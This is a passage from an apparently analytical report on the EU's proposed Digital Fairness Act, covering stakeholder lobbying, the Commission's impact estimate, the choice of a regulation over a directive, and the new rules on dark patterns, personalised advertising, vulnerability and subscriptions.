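This is BEUC's best argument because it concerns the standard that authorities apply, not just how often they apply it. Under the UCPD, a court asks how a reasonably observant shopper would typically react to a page. A large online trader can find out how shoppers actually react by showing different versions of the page to thousands of them and keeping the one that sells most. If that version works by catching people when they are tired or distracted, a judge who imagines an attentive reader may underestimate its effect, and more inspections would not correct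 that error.

In the consultation, several business groups argued that the UCPD, the Consumer Rights Directive, data protection law and the newer digital laws already provide a high level of protection, and that more rules would duplicate them. TikTok saw only a very limited need for further regulation, according to Niestadt. The law partly supports this view, since courts can already consider how a trader uses data when they apply the UCPD's broad tests. But the Fitness Check found that courts have had few chances to do so.

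The industry's best argument is that if the Digital Services Act is already changing how platforms design their interfaces, a new law based on evidence from before 2024 may target practices that are disappearing, and every trader will have to pay for legal advice. By March 2026 the Act had applied in full for two years, so the Commission could no longer say it was too early to measure the Act's effects. It needed to do so in its impact assessment.

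BEUC had already replied that the newer laws are too limited in scope, and Goodwin, which advises companies, also called them "narrow by design". If the EU halted new laws, consumers would keep losing money to practices that no existing law clearly prohibits.

Some of the evidence fits both positions. In July 2026 ECC-Net, the network of European Consumer Centres that helps people with purchases from other EU countries, published a paper based on its own cases (ECC-Net, 2026). The paper identified gaps in enforcement, which industry sees as the problem, and called for stronger and clearer rules, as BEUC does.

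#### The argument in Germany

Germany's Competition & Artificial Intelligence Commission, set up by the economics ministry, recommended at the end of April 2026 that the government not support the DFA and called for a moratorium on EU digital legislation. In *A Moratorium on EU Digital Legislation Is Not a Solution* (2026), the Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs (SVRV) disagreed and urged the government to back the law.

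In January, SVRV's *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026) accepted that reform was necessary but opposed adding "a new layer of individual rules" to existing consumer law. The council wanted the EU to close specific gaps, particularly on influencers, personalised prices and subscriptions, and to simplify the rules on dark patterns and on the information traders must give. This was more practical than either a halt or a general overhaul, because it tied each new rule to an identified gap.

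The lobbying continued until at least 21 October, three weeks before the proposal, when Peters (2026) presented CCIA's case in *Upcoming Digital Fairness Act Risks Duplicating Existing EU Rules, New Explainer Warns*. CCIA wanted the Commission to strengthen enforcement of existing rules and avoid duplicating them, much as it had in 2024. By then it was arguing about the content of a law that the Commission had scheduled a year earlier.

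### The impact assessment

An impact assessment is the study in which the European Commission compares policy options and their costs before it proposes a law. The Commission had defined two problems for the DFA to address in its call for evidence of July 2025. One was a lack of digital fairness, which leads consumers to make poor choices, lose time and money, and suffer harm to their health. The other was unclear and fragmented rules, which raise businesses' costs and make it harder for them to sell across borders.

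The options differed in legal form and in how strictly they would regulate each practice. On addictive design, the Commission compared letting users turn features off with having them off by default. On personalised advertising, its preferred option included a ban that would have protected vulnerable consumers generally. The preferred option would also simplify the law, for example by removing a separate rule on deceptive design in financial services sold at a distance, because the DFA's general rule would cover the same practices.

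#### The €13.7 billion estimate

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) reports in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission estimated its proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer detriment a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 for each inhabitant of the EU. Domínguez de Olazábal advises EDRi, a digital rights group that has campaigned for stronger rules.

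This figure exceeds the total annual loss of €7.9 billion that the Commission estimated in the Fitness Check, but the earlier estimate left out lost time, so the two are not directly comparable. The increase also does not show that consumers' problems have grown since 2024.

Including time makes the estimate more complete, but the total then depends heavily on how an hour is valued. If 100 million consumers each saved ten hours a year, the benefit would be €10 billion at €10 an hour, but the same hours would be worth only €5 billion at €5 an hour. Time lost to addictive design is also hard to measure, because a person who watches videos for an hour longer than planned has usually enjoyed part of that hour, and it is not obvious how much of it to count as lost.

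The estimate is also a forecast that depends on what traders and consumers do after the law applies. For example, a ban on fake countdown timers saves money only if shops remove the timers, and an off switch for autoplay saves time only for people who find and use it.

#### Costs to business and the value of personalised advertising

The €13.7 billion is the benefit before costs are subtracted. Traders would have to redesign interfaces, check their subscriptions and train staff, and some would lose sales they now make through practices the DFA would prohibit. Those lost sales are a cost to the trader but not necessarily to society, since the customer keeps the money or spends it elsewhere.

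In October 2025, advertisers' supporters argued in Euronews (2025) that a law amounting to a ban on using personal data for advertising would raise costs, particularly for small firms, and that the Commission's impact assessment should at least compare the economic effects. They claimed that personalised advertising brings EU businesses at least €100 billion in additional sales, adds at least €25 billion to the EU's economic output and supports around 600,000 jobs. They also cited a finding that at least 75% of small and medium-sized firms would struggle to find customers without it.

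The request for a comparison was reasonable, but these figures describe the value of all personalised advertising, so they would measure the cost of the DFA only if the law ended the practice. The proposed advertising rule would apply only to profiling of known minors and profiling based on especially sensitive data, such as health or religion. The Digital Services Act already bars online platforms from much of this. A shoe shop could still show adults advertisements based on the shoes they had looked at, subject to data protection law.

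#### The Scrutiny Board's opinion

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks both evaluations and impact assessments, and lobbyists often mentioned it. In March 2026, DIGITALEUROPE and its industry co-signatories wrote that the Board had found the evidence base for the DFA insufficiently robust. But they were citing the Board's 2024 opinion on the Fitness Check. The Board could not have been judging the €13.7 billion estimate, which the Commission published only with the proposal.

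The Board's earlier objection that people's perceptions are a poor measure of losses would also apply to the Commission's new estimate if it was built on the same kind of survey answers. The Board's verdict is probably in SEC(2026) 1100, which the Commission lists on the cover of the proposal. The Board's 2024 opinion appeared in the same series, as SEC(2024) 245.

### Two stronger protections that the Commission left out

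The Commission considered but rejected requiring services to turn attention-maximising features off by default for everyone. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, this was partly because the requirement would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Instead, Article 17 would largely require traders to provide an off switch for features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and streaks (rewards for using a service every day).

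The difference matters because most people leave settings as they find them. If autoplay is off by default, a user who wants it has to turn it on once, whereas an off switch requires a user who doesn't want it to know that the setting exists, find it and change it on every service. Domínguez de Olazábal compared this with cookie banners, where companies took a choice meant to protect people and made it hard to use.

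The Commission's reasons have some merit. Many people like autoplay when they are watching a series, and turning it off by default would inconvenience them to protect others. But they could turn it back on with a single tap, so the argument from consumers' experience is weaker than the one from business models, and a company whose income depends on people staying longer than they intended has a poor claim to protection. The 58% in the consultation cannot settle the matter, for the reasons given above, but it does show that the opt-in was a mainstream request among people who wanted the EU to act.

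The other protection disappeared later. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities more generally, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in Article 12, the proposal's rule on advertising. The omission is striking because von der Leyen had singled out profiling that exploits vulnerabilities when she set the mandate. In the consultation, 85% of those who wanted action on unfair personalisation supported restricting advertising that uses information about people's vulnerabilities, nearly the highest figure for any measure on that topic.

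Journalists had a draft of the proposal before the Commission adopted it on 11 November. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten manipulative online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026), published on 9 November, reported on the dark patterns that the Commission planned to ban, from fake notifications to free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions. The adopted proposal lists ten deceptive designs, the same number as the leaked draft.

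The lack of the wider advertising ban would matter most for adults in difficulty. A lender might infer from someone's browsing that they are short of money, and show them advertisements for expensive credit on its own website late at night. Article 12 would not prohibit this, because the person is not a minor and being short of money is not one of the special categories of data, such as health or religion, that the article covers. The wider ban could have prohibited it directly. Without it, an authority would have to show, under the general tests for unfair practices, that the advertisements were likely to distort the decisions of the people who saw them.

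## Why the Commission chose a regulation over a directive

The Commission began work on the Digital Fairness Act before deciding what kind of law it would be. In a 2025 document, it called the act a "Proposal for a Directive/Regulation" on strengthening consumer protection "in the digital environment". That working title mentioned neither offline trade nor the repeal of the UCPD, although the eventual proposal covers both.

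For more than a year, it was unclear what legal form the Commission would choose. Christoph Busch, a professor of European business law at Osnabrück, attended a meeting of the Commission's consumer policy advisory group in December 2024 and afterwards said the DFA might be only a package of amendments to existing laws, according to Tamim's *Will the Digital Fairness Act be a Regulation?* In January 2026, SVRV still considered both form and substance "largely open". Isabelle Pérignon, the Commission's director for consumers, gave a clearer signal that March at a conference held by the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank. She said the Commission wanted stronger rules and "if possible indeed a regulation", as the EU Digital Fairness Act Newsletter's *A Growing Stakeholder Divide on the DFA* reported.

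A month later the Commission adopted a general policy that also favoured regulations. In *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), it promised to make more use of "exhaustive regulations", which contain a complete set of rules on their subject, for matters with a strong single market dimension. It wanted to limit gold-plating, the adding of national requirements beyond what EU law demands. The policy made a regulation more likely but did not guarantee one, because the Commission also wrote that the choice of legal act must be well founded in each case.

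### The alternatives

The most cautious option was to amend the UCPD by another directive, as the EU had done in 2019 and 2024. DSA Observatory (2026), a research project at the University of Amsterdam, proposed changes to the UCPD's basic concepts that would have suited this approach. One would widen the definition of commercial practices to cover all the designs and influences that people encounter online. Another would clarify that a trader breaches professional diligence by exploiting "digital asymmetry", its advantage in knowledge and power over its users. Since the general clause depends on professional diligence, courts could then apply its ban to manipulative designs more easily.

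An amending directive would have let each member state fit the changes into its own law. It would also have required another round of transposition, and many states had transposed the 2019 directive late.

The Commission could instead have kept the UCPD and added a separate regulation for digital practices. Busch, Fletcher and Ledger (2026) made recommendations in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* that would have fitted this model. They wanted a new, targeted rule on addictive design because they thought it more coherent than refining the UCPD. But they saw no need to fundamentally revise the average consumer standard, and they preferred to use "fairness by design" to interpret professional diligence rather than make it a new duty. They wrote the report for CERRE and were solely responsible for its content. The project's supporters included Apple, Temu and TikTok, which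 are CERRE members.

The drawback of a separate regulation is that many websites would fall under both laws. If a shopping app showed a fake countdown timer and rewarded customers for opening the app every day, an authority would have to apply national law to the timer and the EU regulation to the rewards.

The Commission chose to repeal the UCPD and put both its existing rules and the new ones into a regulation. The table shows how the options would differ for the false stock notice from the first section and for a new rule, such as a duty to provide an off switch for autoplay.

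| Option | Ban on a false stock notice | Duty to provide an off switch | Work for national parliaments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the UCPD by directive | 27 national laws | 27 national laws | Transpose every new rule |
| Keep the UCPD and add a digital regulation | 27 national laws | One EU regulation | Adapt enforcement of the new rules |
| Repeal the UCPD and replace it with a regulation | One EU regulation | One EU regulation | Remove the old rules and adapt enforcement |

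In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert statements, Busch called the proposal the biggest reform of consumer law in 20 years and stressed that it went beyond selective additions to existing directives.

### One text in place of 27

The European Commission argues in its explanatory memorandum that a regulation would replace 27 national regimes and leave less room for diverging national interpretations. But it also describes the UCPD there as a maximum harmonisation measure that already establishes "a single, common set of rules". If member states already have to apply the same standard, it is unclear how much a regulation would add.

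The Court of Justice has enforced that standard strictly. In *VTB-VAB* (2009) it considered Belgium's general ban, with some exceptions, on combined offers, in which a customer who buys one product gets another free or at a discount. The oil company Total gave its loyalty card holders three weeks of free breakdown assistance when they bought at least 25 litres of petrol, and VTB-VAB, which sold breakdown assistance, sued. In a case decided with it, a lingerie shop objected to a magazine that came with a discount voucher for lingerie. The Court held that the UCPD did not allow the Belgian ban. Combined offers are not on the blacklist, so a national court may prohibit one only after examining the circumstances and finding it unfair.

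The Court applied the same reasoning to Germany in *Plus Warenhandelsgesellschaft* (2010). The supermarket chain Plus gave customers points for their purchases, and 20 points gave them free entry to a lottery draw. German law banned traders from making entry to a competition or prize draw conditional on a purchase. The Court found this ban incompatible with the UCPD, although the ban was also meant to protect competitors. Only national rules that protect competitors' interests alone, or that deal with transactions between businesses, fall outside the directive.

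These judgments undermine the argument about gold-plating, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog lists among the official reasons for a regulation. Stricter national bans are already unlawful within the UCPD's scope, and the DFA would keep the existing exceptions.

The same judgments show a weakness of directives. A national law that conflicts with the UCPD can remain in force, and deter traders, until someone challenges it. Plus ran its promotion in 2004, and the Court ruled more than five years later. A regulation would not prevent every such conflict, since a parliament could still pass an incompatible law, but it would avoid the errors that parliaments make when they transpose a directive into national law.

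Transposition errors can also leave consumers with too little protection. In *Commission v Belgium* (2014), the Court found that Belgium had wrongly excluded dentists, physiotherapists and members of the liberal professions, such as lawyers, from its law implementing the UCPD. Under a regulation, the EU definition of a trader would apply directly to Belgian dentists.

Replacing the directive with a regulation would not remove the national differences that come from judges. German courts demand more information from traders who advertise with health or environmental claims, an approach known as the *Strengeprinzip* (principle of strictness). Wettbewerbszentrale (2025), a German association that sues traders for unfair competition, cites it as an example of the current law's flexibility. German judges developed this approach while applying the same average-consumer test as the rest of the EU,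 and they could continue it under the DFA unless the Court of Justice stopped them.

Other differences come from national rules that the UCPD never replaced, such as the subscription laws that Busch and colleagues note are growing in number. Putting the UCPD's existing rules into a regulation would not affect these laws. To reduce these differences, the EU would need common rules on subscriptions, which it could also adopt in a directive.

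A single text would therefore bring a modest gain. It would prevent mistakes and delays in transposition and give every court the same wording to interpret, but it would do much less to reduce the divergent interpretations that the Commission emphasises.

### Binding rules in place of guidance

In December 2021 the Commission published 129 pages of guidance on interpreting the UCPD. The guidance explains how the UCPD's broad terms apply to practices the directive does not mention, including dark patterns, personalisation and influencer marketing. National courts may find the guidance persuasive but do not have to follow it, so an authority that relies on it against a trader must still convince the judge that the Commission has read the law correctly.

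The DFA would turn some of these interpretations into law, including two that Sibony and colleagues welcomed. Article 3(3) would state that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, and Article 5(3) would recognise that personal circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make people vulnerable. Article 3(3) would settle the point on which national rulings have diverged, so it could decide cases about addictive feeds.

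This is a good reason to change the text, but the change does not require a regulation. The EU could have added the same sentence about continued use to the UCPD, and it would have become binding in every member state once national parliaments had transposed it. A regulation would achieve the same result sooner and without the risk that 27 parliaments word the rule differently.

The Court of Justice can also update the law without new legislation. In *Compass Banca* (2024) it held that national courts may take cognitive biases into account when they apply the average-consumer test, provided it is established that the bias is likely to affect a reasonably well-informed and observant person enough to materially distort their behaviour. The ruling binds courts throughout the EU, and Busch and colleagues cite it as evidence that the average-consumer concept is flexible enough to keep. They recommended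 recording it in the DFA's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. But the Court can rule only on questions brought before it, and few cases on digital practices reach it.

Wettbewerbszentrale argued for keeping the UCPD's general bans and supporting them with guidance. It believed that detailed rules quickly become outdated, while guidance can promote a consistent understanding across the EU and give claimants strong arguments in court. It could cite cases from its own experience in which German courts had applied the existing law to fake timers, nagging, and a pop-up that forced online banking customers to accept or reject new terms before continuing.

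These cases show that the UCPD can work against dark patterns in countries where someone regularly sues. They are less informative about countries without such a litigant. Guidance helps a claimant who is already in court, whereas a clear rule can make it worthwhile to sue. Still, no regulation could include everything in a 129-page document full of examples, so the Commission would probably have to issue new guidance on the DFA.

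### Recital 5 and enforcement by the Commission

The remaining reason is enforcement. In recital 5 of the proposal, the Commission links the choice of a regulation to its plan to investigate and punish some EU-wide infringements itself under the new CPC Regulation, which it could do only for provisions that apply directly. In the explanatory memorandum, it calls the change of form a "legal precondition" for such central enforcement.

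A directive creates duties for member states and cannot by itself impose duties on a company. The Court of Justice confirmed this in *Faccini Dori* (1994). Paola Faccini Dori had signed up for an English correspondence course at Milan's central railway station and then changed her mind. An EU directive gave consumers the right to cancel such contracts, but Italy had not yet transposed it. The Court held that she could not rely on the directive against the company that sold her the course.

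The Commission would face a similar obstacle if it tried to fine a web shop for showing false stock notices across the EU. Because the shop's duties come from national laws, the Commission would have to prove that the shop broke Finnish law, German law and many others. Under the DFA, it could rely on a single article.

The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls this "the more important reason" for the regulation, ahead of harmonisation. Two officials' remarks at the CERRE conference in March 2026 are good evidence for that reading. Pérignon said that a regulation could be the basis for additional enforcement powers. Martins Prieditis, a deputy head of unit in the Commission's justice department, said that giving the Commission direct powers in major cross-border cases would probably require moving some consumer rules from directives into regulations, according to the EU Digital Fairness Act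 Newsletter. Both spoke before the Commission announced its general preference for regulations in April.

The title of the proposed CPC Regulation fits this explanation too. It lists seven regulations that the Commission wants to amend, on matters such as air passengers' rights and geo-blocking (refusing to serve customers from other member states), but no directive on consumers' rights against traders.

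Enforcement also explains why the Commission did not settle for a separate digital regulation. It could then have enforced new rules on matters such as addictive design, but the older bans on false stock notices, fake closing-down sales and hidden advertising would have remained in national law. Many of the infringements that appear across the EU at once break these older bans. An amending directive would not have helped with enforcement at all, and enforcement is the only one of the Commission's three reasons that a directive could not largely satisfy.

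#### Whether direct application is really necessary

"Legal precondition" may be too strong a phrase. The European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised the euro area's largest banks since 2014. Under the 2013 regulation that gave it this task, it applies national laws where the EU's banking rules are in directives. An EU body can therefore supervise companies under national law if EU legislation provides for it.

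The same regulation has different rules for fines. The ECB can itself fine banks for breaches of directly applicable EU law, but when a bank breaches a national law that transposes a directive, the ECB generally has to ask the national authority to open proceedings. The Commission wants to impose its own fines on traders, so the comparison mostly supports its position. It also suggests that a system based on national laws would be possible, but slow, and awkward for cases that cover many countries.

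A more serious weakness is that the argument depends on another proposal. It justifies a regulation only if the Commission should have these powers, and Parliament and the Council may decide that it should not. The case for a regulation would then rest on the smaller benefits of a single text and binding interpretations. If the two institutions instead approved the powers but turned the DFA back into a directive, the Commission would have no directly applicable rules on unfair practices to enforce.

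The Commission has not applied the argument to all of consumer law, since it proposes to amend the Consumer Rights Directive rather than replace it with a regulation. By the logic of recital 5, the Commission could not itself fine a web shop merely for failing to honour a customer's right to return a coat. It could act if the shop also misled customers about that right, because this would be an unfair commercial practice under the DFA.

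### Legal basis, subsidiarity and proportionality

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) is the legal basis that fits the DFA, as it allows measures to harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. The EU adopted the UCPD under the predecessor of this article. Because Article 114 refers to "measures", it permits regulations as well as directives. Article 169, the treaty's article on consumer protection, would not suit a fully harmonised law, because member states may keep or introduce stricter protection when the EU adopts measures under it to support national consumer policy.

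Article 114 does not give the EU a general power to regulate markets. In its first *Tobacco Advertising* judgment (2000), the Court of Justice annulled a directive because the EU had not shown that all of its bans would remove obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition. The DFA's rules on price claims and subscriptions should meet this test easily, since differing national rules make it harder to sell across borders. The rules on addictive design may be more open to challenge. Busch and colleagues observed that the debate on the DFA had moved beyond economic interests to social concerns, especially the protection of minors. The Court accepts that a law under Article 114 may pursue health or consumer protection, so long as it also improves the internal market. The Commission can argue that an app developer should not have to design a different feed for each country.

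Subsidiarity is the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Much of the DFA easily meets this test because, under full harmonisation, only the EU can add a new dark pattern to the blacklist. The case for EU action is weaker for a purely local sale at a market stall, which raises few cross-border issues. But the UCPD already covers that sale, so the DFA would not expand the EU's role there.

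Proportionality limits both the content and the form of EU action to what is necessary. When the member states signed the Single European Act in 1986, they recorded that the Commission would favour directives in harmonisation proposals that required changes to national legislation. A 1997 protocol extended this preference to EU legislation generally, other things being equal. The Lisbon Treaty dropped it in 2009, and the TFEU now requires the institutions to choose the type of act case by case, in line with proportionality. In its April 2026 policy, the Commission reversed the old preference for directives in single market legislation.

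Central enforcement is again the best argument that a regulation is necessary, because a directive would not be enough to let the Commission impose fines. If the aim were only to clarify the law, an amending directive would interfere less with national legal systems.

### What the change would cost

#### National codes, and the German example

Under a regulation, national parliaments would still have to remove most of the provisions they used to transpose the UCPD. The Court of Justice held in *Variola* (1973) that member states may not copy a regulation into national law in a way that conceals its EU origin.

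This would be difficult in Germany, which put those provisions into its Act against Unfair Competition (UWG). The Act protects competitors, consumers and other market participants together. Its ban on misleading conduct, for example, covers both a family buying a coat and an office buying paper. The DFA would govern only sales to consumers. Germany would have to leave the family's purchase to the DFA and keep a national rule for the office's, and courts might gradually interpret the two rules differently.

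A Bundestag bill also added definitions of terms such as "general environmental claim" to the UWG to carry out the EU's 2024 directive on the green transition. Schmidt-Kessel, a law professor who gave the Bundestag his opinion on implementing EU consumer rules, noted that Germany usually divides such rules between the UWG and its civil code. He warned that those interpreting the rules should not lose sight of how the parts work together. The DFA would give them a third text to consider.

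The work is manageable, because German law already enforces EU regulations through the UWG. Wettbewerbszentrale explains that claimants can use the UWG against companies that breach the General Data Protection Regulation. In February 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Bamberg found that a ticket seller had breached both the Digital Services Act, which is a regulation, and the UWG by pressing customers to buy insurance, according to the law firm Heuking (2026). Germany could keep its system of warning letters and court injunctions and link it to the DFA.

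Time may be the harder constraint. The DFA would apply 12 months after it enters into force, and national parliaments would have to adapt their laws in the same period, less than half the time they had for the UCPD. In its April 2026 policy, the European Commission promised "feasible and credible" deadlines that would give businesses and authorities enough time to adapt. If a country missed the deadline, the DFA would still take precedence over conflicting national provisions, but traders there would have two versions of the rules in force and might need a lawyer to tell them which applied.

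#### Broad terms and national courts

National courts would still decide most cases and interpret terms such as "professional diligence". In the Bamberg judgment, for example, the court objected to the combination of loaded wording, repeated prompts and a misleading label on the button for refusing insurance, but did not consider the use of colour to highlight the offer sufficient on its own. A court in Lisbon could judge the same design differently, and the DFA would not require it to follow a German court.

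Elisa Rudolph, a lawyer at the German e-commerce association bevh, objected on the day of the proposal that its new, undefined legal terms would cause uncertainty (APA-OTS, *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel*, 2026). She asked how a trader could know with sufficient certainty whether an advertisement's audience includes vulnerable customers. Her objection is reasonable, but a directive with the same wording would cause the same uncertainty, and national parliaments could add to it by rephrasing the terms.

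A regulation would make it easier for courts across the EU to follow the same interpretation, because they could apply a Court of Justice ruling on an article of the DFA to the same text. Central enforcement might bring such rulings sooner, because companies could challenge the Commission's decisions before the EU courts without waiting for a national judge to refer a question. Sibony and colleagues were rightly cautious in writing that a regulation "may reduce interpretative fragmentation".

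#### Less room for member states to act first

National laws can serve as trials for EU legislation. Germany and France, for example, introduced cancellation buttons when EU law had no general equivalent, and by March 2026 BEUC was calling for an EU-wide button. If the two countries had had to wait for an EU rule, the EU would have had less experience to draw on.

The UCPD already prevents member states from experimenting with their own rules within its scope. The DFA would do the same for subjects it newly regulates, such as subscriptions, to the extent that its rules on them were exhaustive. Companies would have fewer national differences to deal with, which is a substantial benefit for a small seller. But the rules would adapt more slowly whenever the EU as a whole was slow to act.

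The proposal would partly make up for this by letting the Commission add to the list of banned interface designs through delegated acts, without a full legislative procedure. The Commission could then update the law faster when a new online trick appears. Sibony and colleagues point out that this power covers only digital practices, so it would not help with new tricks in door-to-door selling. Member states could still act first on those, under the exception for unsolicited home visits.

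## What the regulation would keep, change and add

The DFA would repeal the UCPD in full but keep most of its rules, several of them under the same article numbers. The Commission has changed little in these rules, but two of its changes affect terms that many other rules depend on. Most of the new material is in Chapter III, on digital fairness.

| Subject | UCPD | DFA |
|---|---|---|
| General clause | Bans practices that fall short of professional diligence and materially distort behaviour | The same |
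| Misleading and aggressive practices | Unfair if likely to change a transactional decision | The same |
| Transactional decision | Covers buying, paying, keeping, disposing of a product or using a contractual right | Also covers continuing to use a service |
| Grounds of vulnerability | Infirmity, age, credulity | Disability, age, credulity, or a sufficiently grave misfortune or circumstance |
| Specific digital duties | None | Chapter III, with every breach unfair in itself |
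| Blacklist | Two parts, which only Parliament and the Council can change | A further part on interface designs, which the Commission could update |
| Stricter national rules | Allowed for financial services, immovable property, home visits and sales excursions | The same |

### The rules that would stay

In its explanatory memorandum, the European Commission promises to keep the substance of the UCPD "while maintaining the level of consumer protection". This includes the general clause, the provisions on misleading and aggressive practices, and the blacklist. The false "only five left" notice would therefore still be a misleading action, for the same reasons as now. The Court of Justice's past rulings would also remain useful, because national courts would interpret largely the same concepts.

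The blacklist now contains twelve entries from Directive 2024/825, the recent directive on the green transition. Among other things, these entries ban:

- calling a product "eco-friendly" without recognised excellent environmental performance
- claiming that a product is climate neutral because its maker pays to offset emissions elsewhere
- presenting a product as repairable when it is not
- hiding from consumers that a software update will make a device work worse

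The Commission's commitment covers the whole blacklist, so these bans should survive the repeal. A cosmetics company that removed a "climate neutral" label in September could not bring it back under the DFA. The 2024 directive also tightened the rules on misleading actions. A company that advertises "carbon neutral by 2040", for example, now needs a detailed public plan with measurable targets, which an independent expert must check regularly. This requirement should also survive, since it is part of those rules. The repeal would be more awkward for national parliaments, which would have to delete provisions they had only recently passed.

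Since 2022 the UCPD has also required member states to give consumers harmed by an unfair practice access to compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or an end to the contract. The Commission does not list these remedies among the rules it would carry over, but removing them would contradict its promise to maintain the level of protection. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog assumes they would remain, since it describes the new digital rules as linked to the general clause "and its remedies".

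Each member state currently sets the conditions for these remedies and may consider how serious the practice was and how much damage it caused. If the DFA left those conditions to the states, a customer in Munich and a customer in Helsinki who bought the same coat because of the same false notice could still receive different amounts.

### A digital title for a law on all trade

These inherited rules also cover a furniture shop that advertises a fake closing-down sale and a salesman who refuses to leave a customer's home. Sibony and colleagues therefore consider "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation" a more accurate title. They recognise that a law's name can express a political priority, but do not think this justifies a misleading name. They think "digital fairness" is already prominent enough as the title of Chapter III, and that the recitals could add any further emphasis.

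The European Commission presented the proposal as a way to give consumers the same high level of protection online as offline. That aim explains the short title, because the Commission mainly wants to change the online rules. The full title also mentions offline trade, but few shopkeepers or market traders read full titles, and they could reasonably assume that a "Digital Fairness Act" does not apply to them.

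The mistake would do little harm at first because the trader's duties would hardly change. It would do more harm if the trader, or a customer with a complaint, kept looking for the rules in a national statute that no longer contained them.

### Continued use as a decision

Under Article 3(3), continuing to use a service would count as a transactional decision. This would widen every test inherited from the Directive outside the blacklist, because those tests all depend on such a decision.

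Suppose a free video app notifies a user that a friend has just posted something, although the friend has not. The user looks for the post and then watches other videos for half an hour. Because the user has bought nothing, the company could argue today that the notification did not distort a transactional decision. Article 3(3) would remove that defence. This change is important for services that depend on advertising because, as Domínguez de Olazábal notes, businesses increasingly profit from keeping people engaged even when they buy nothing.

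The change would not make endless feeds unlawful in general. Under the tests carried over from the directive, an authority would still have to show deception, aggressive pressure or a lack of professional diligence. It would also have to show that this conduct was likely to keep people watching, which may be difficult if they like the videos.

### Who counts as vulnerable

The UCPD's rule on vulnerable groups lists "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 5(3) of the DFA would replace infirmity with disability and keep age and credulity. The article would also add any "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The Commission took these words from the UCPD's article on aggressive practices.

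Sibony and colleagues welcome the DFA's reference to personal circumstances as a clarification. A healthy man of 45 whose wife has just died fits none of the UCPD's three listed grounds for vulnerability unless he is unusually credulous. Under the DFA, a court could consider his bereavement when examining how an undertaker sells expensive coffins to grieving families.

Domínguez de Olazábal objects under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough", arguing that vulnerability online depends on the situation. Financial pressure, exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how someone responds to a sales technique, and companies can infer these weaknesses from people's behaviour and adapt to them. Many such states are too ordinary to pass a test of gravity. A nurse shopping on her phone after a night shift may be easy to steer, but a court could well decide that her tiredness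 is not grave enough.

The two readings depend on different views of the current law. If the UCPD's three grounds are a complete list, the DFA would widen protection by adding a fourth. But the Commission treated the list as open in its non-binding 2021 guidance and included vulnerabilities that depend on context. Compared with that guidance, a gravity requirement would raise the threshold. The new wording would probably strengthen the widower's case and weaken the nurse's.

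The heading overstates the problem in one respect, because the gravity test as worded applies to misfortunes and circumstances, so children and disabled people would not have to meet it. People with a temporary illness might have to meet it, because a few weeks of depression could count as an infirmity but not as a disability. Parliament and the Council could resolve most of this problem by requiring only that a circumstance impair the consumer's judgement, however grave it is.

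Some MEPs doubt that the law should distinguish between average and vulnerable consumers online. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Christel Schaldemose, a Social Democrat, told the consumer protection committee on 9 November that most people can be deceived online. Jeannette Baljeu of the liberal Renew group made a similar point. If they are right, a wider definition of vulnerability would help less than a more realistic picture of the average consumer.

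Online retailers have the opposite concern. Elisa Rudolph, the bevh lawyer, also objected that traders would have to prove they did not know that an advertisement's target group included vulnerable people, according to APA-OTS. A shop can predict that a toy advertisement will interest children, but it usually cannot tell whether a customer has been bereaved.

If the DFA kept the UCPD's foreseeability condition, a clothing shop would not be responsible for a customer's misfortune that it had no reason to suspect. But a company that profiles its customers for signs of distress would find it harder to claim that it did not know about their difficulties.

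### The new duties in Chapter III

The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog counts nearly twenty new obligations in Chapter III and calls them "fairly specific". The table outlines the main ones.

| Article | Practice | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Deceptive interfaces | No designs likely to deceive, manipulate or materially distort behaviour, and an outright ban on ten designs |
| 11 | Influencer marketing | Label every commercial message, do not urge minors to buy, and do not promote dangerous products |
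| 12 | Personalised advertising | No profiling of known minors and no profiling based on sensitive data |
| 13 | Personalised prices | No profiling-based prices reasonably likely to harm people the trader knows to be minors or vulnerable |
| 14 | Virtual currencies | Show prices in real money, and disable the currency for minors unless a parent approves |
| 17 | Addictive features | Provide an off switch |
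| 29 | Circumvention | No conduct that undermines compliance with Chapter III |

The DFA would also stop traders from offering minors progress in online games for real money, and would set rules for AI agents that shop for consumers. According to the European Commission, traders would have to make prices clear when they change with demand, as they can for concerts and sports events. Subscriptions would be easier to cancel, and traders could no longer impose unwanted automatic renewals.

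Several of the rules would fill gaps that the Commission found in its Fitness Check. Article 14, for example, deals with in-game money that hides what things cost. If a game sells 100 gems for €4.99 and a hat for 60 gems, it would have to show the player that the hat costs about €2.99. The article also allows an estimated value, which is useful because many games sell larger bundles at a discount. A player who paid €39.99 for 1,000 gems would spend about €2.40 on the same hat.

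Under the rule on free trials, someone who signs up for a free month of a film service would receive a reminder when the month ends. A paid contract would start only if they then expressly agreed to it. Today, customers who forget about a trial can end up with a paid subscription.

The law professor Christoph Busch supports this rule, but points out in the expert statements by him and his colleagues that it covers only free trials. A film service could avoid the rule by charging one euro for the first month. Article 29 might help against a company that introduced the charge purely to escape the rule, but the company could argue that the rule never covered paid trials. It would be simpler to extend the rule to trials at a token price, as Busch suggests.

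#### "Only five left" under Article 10

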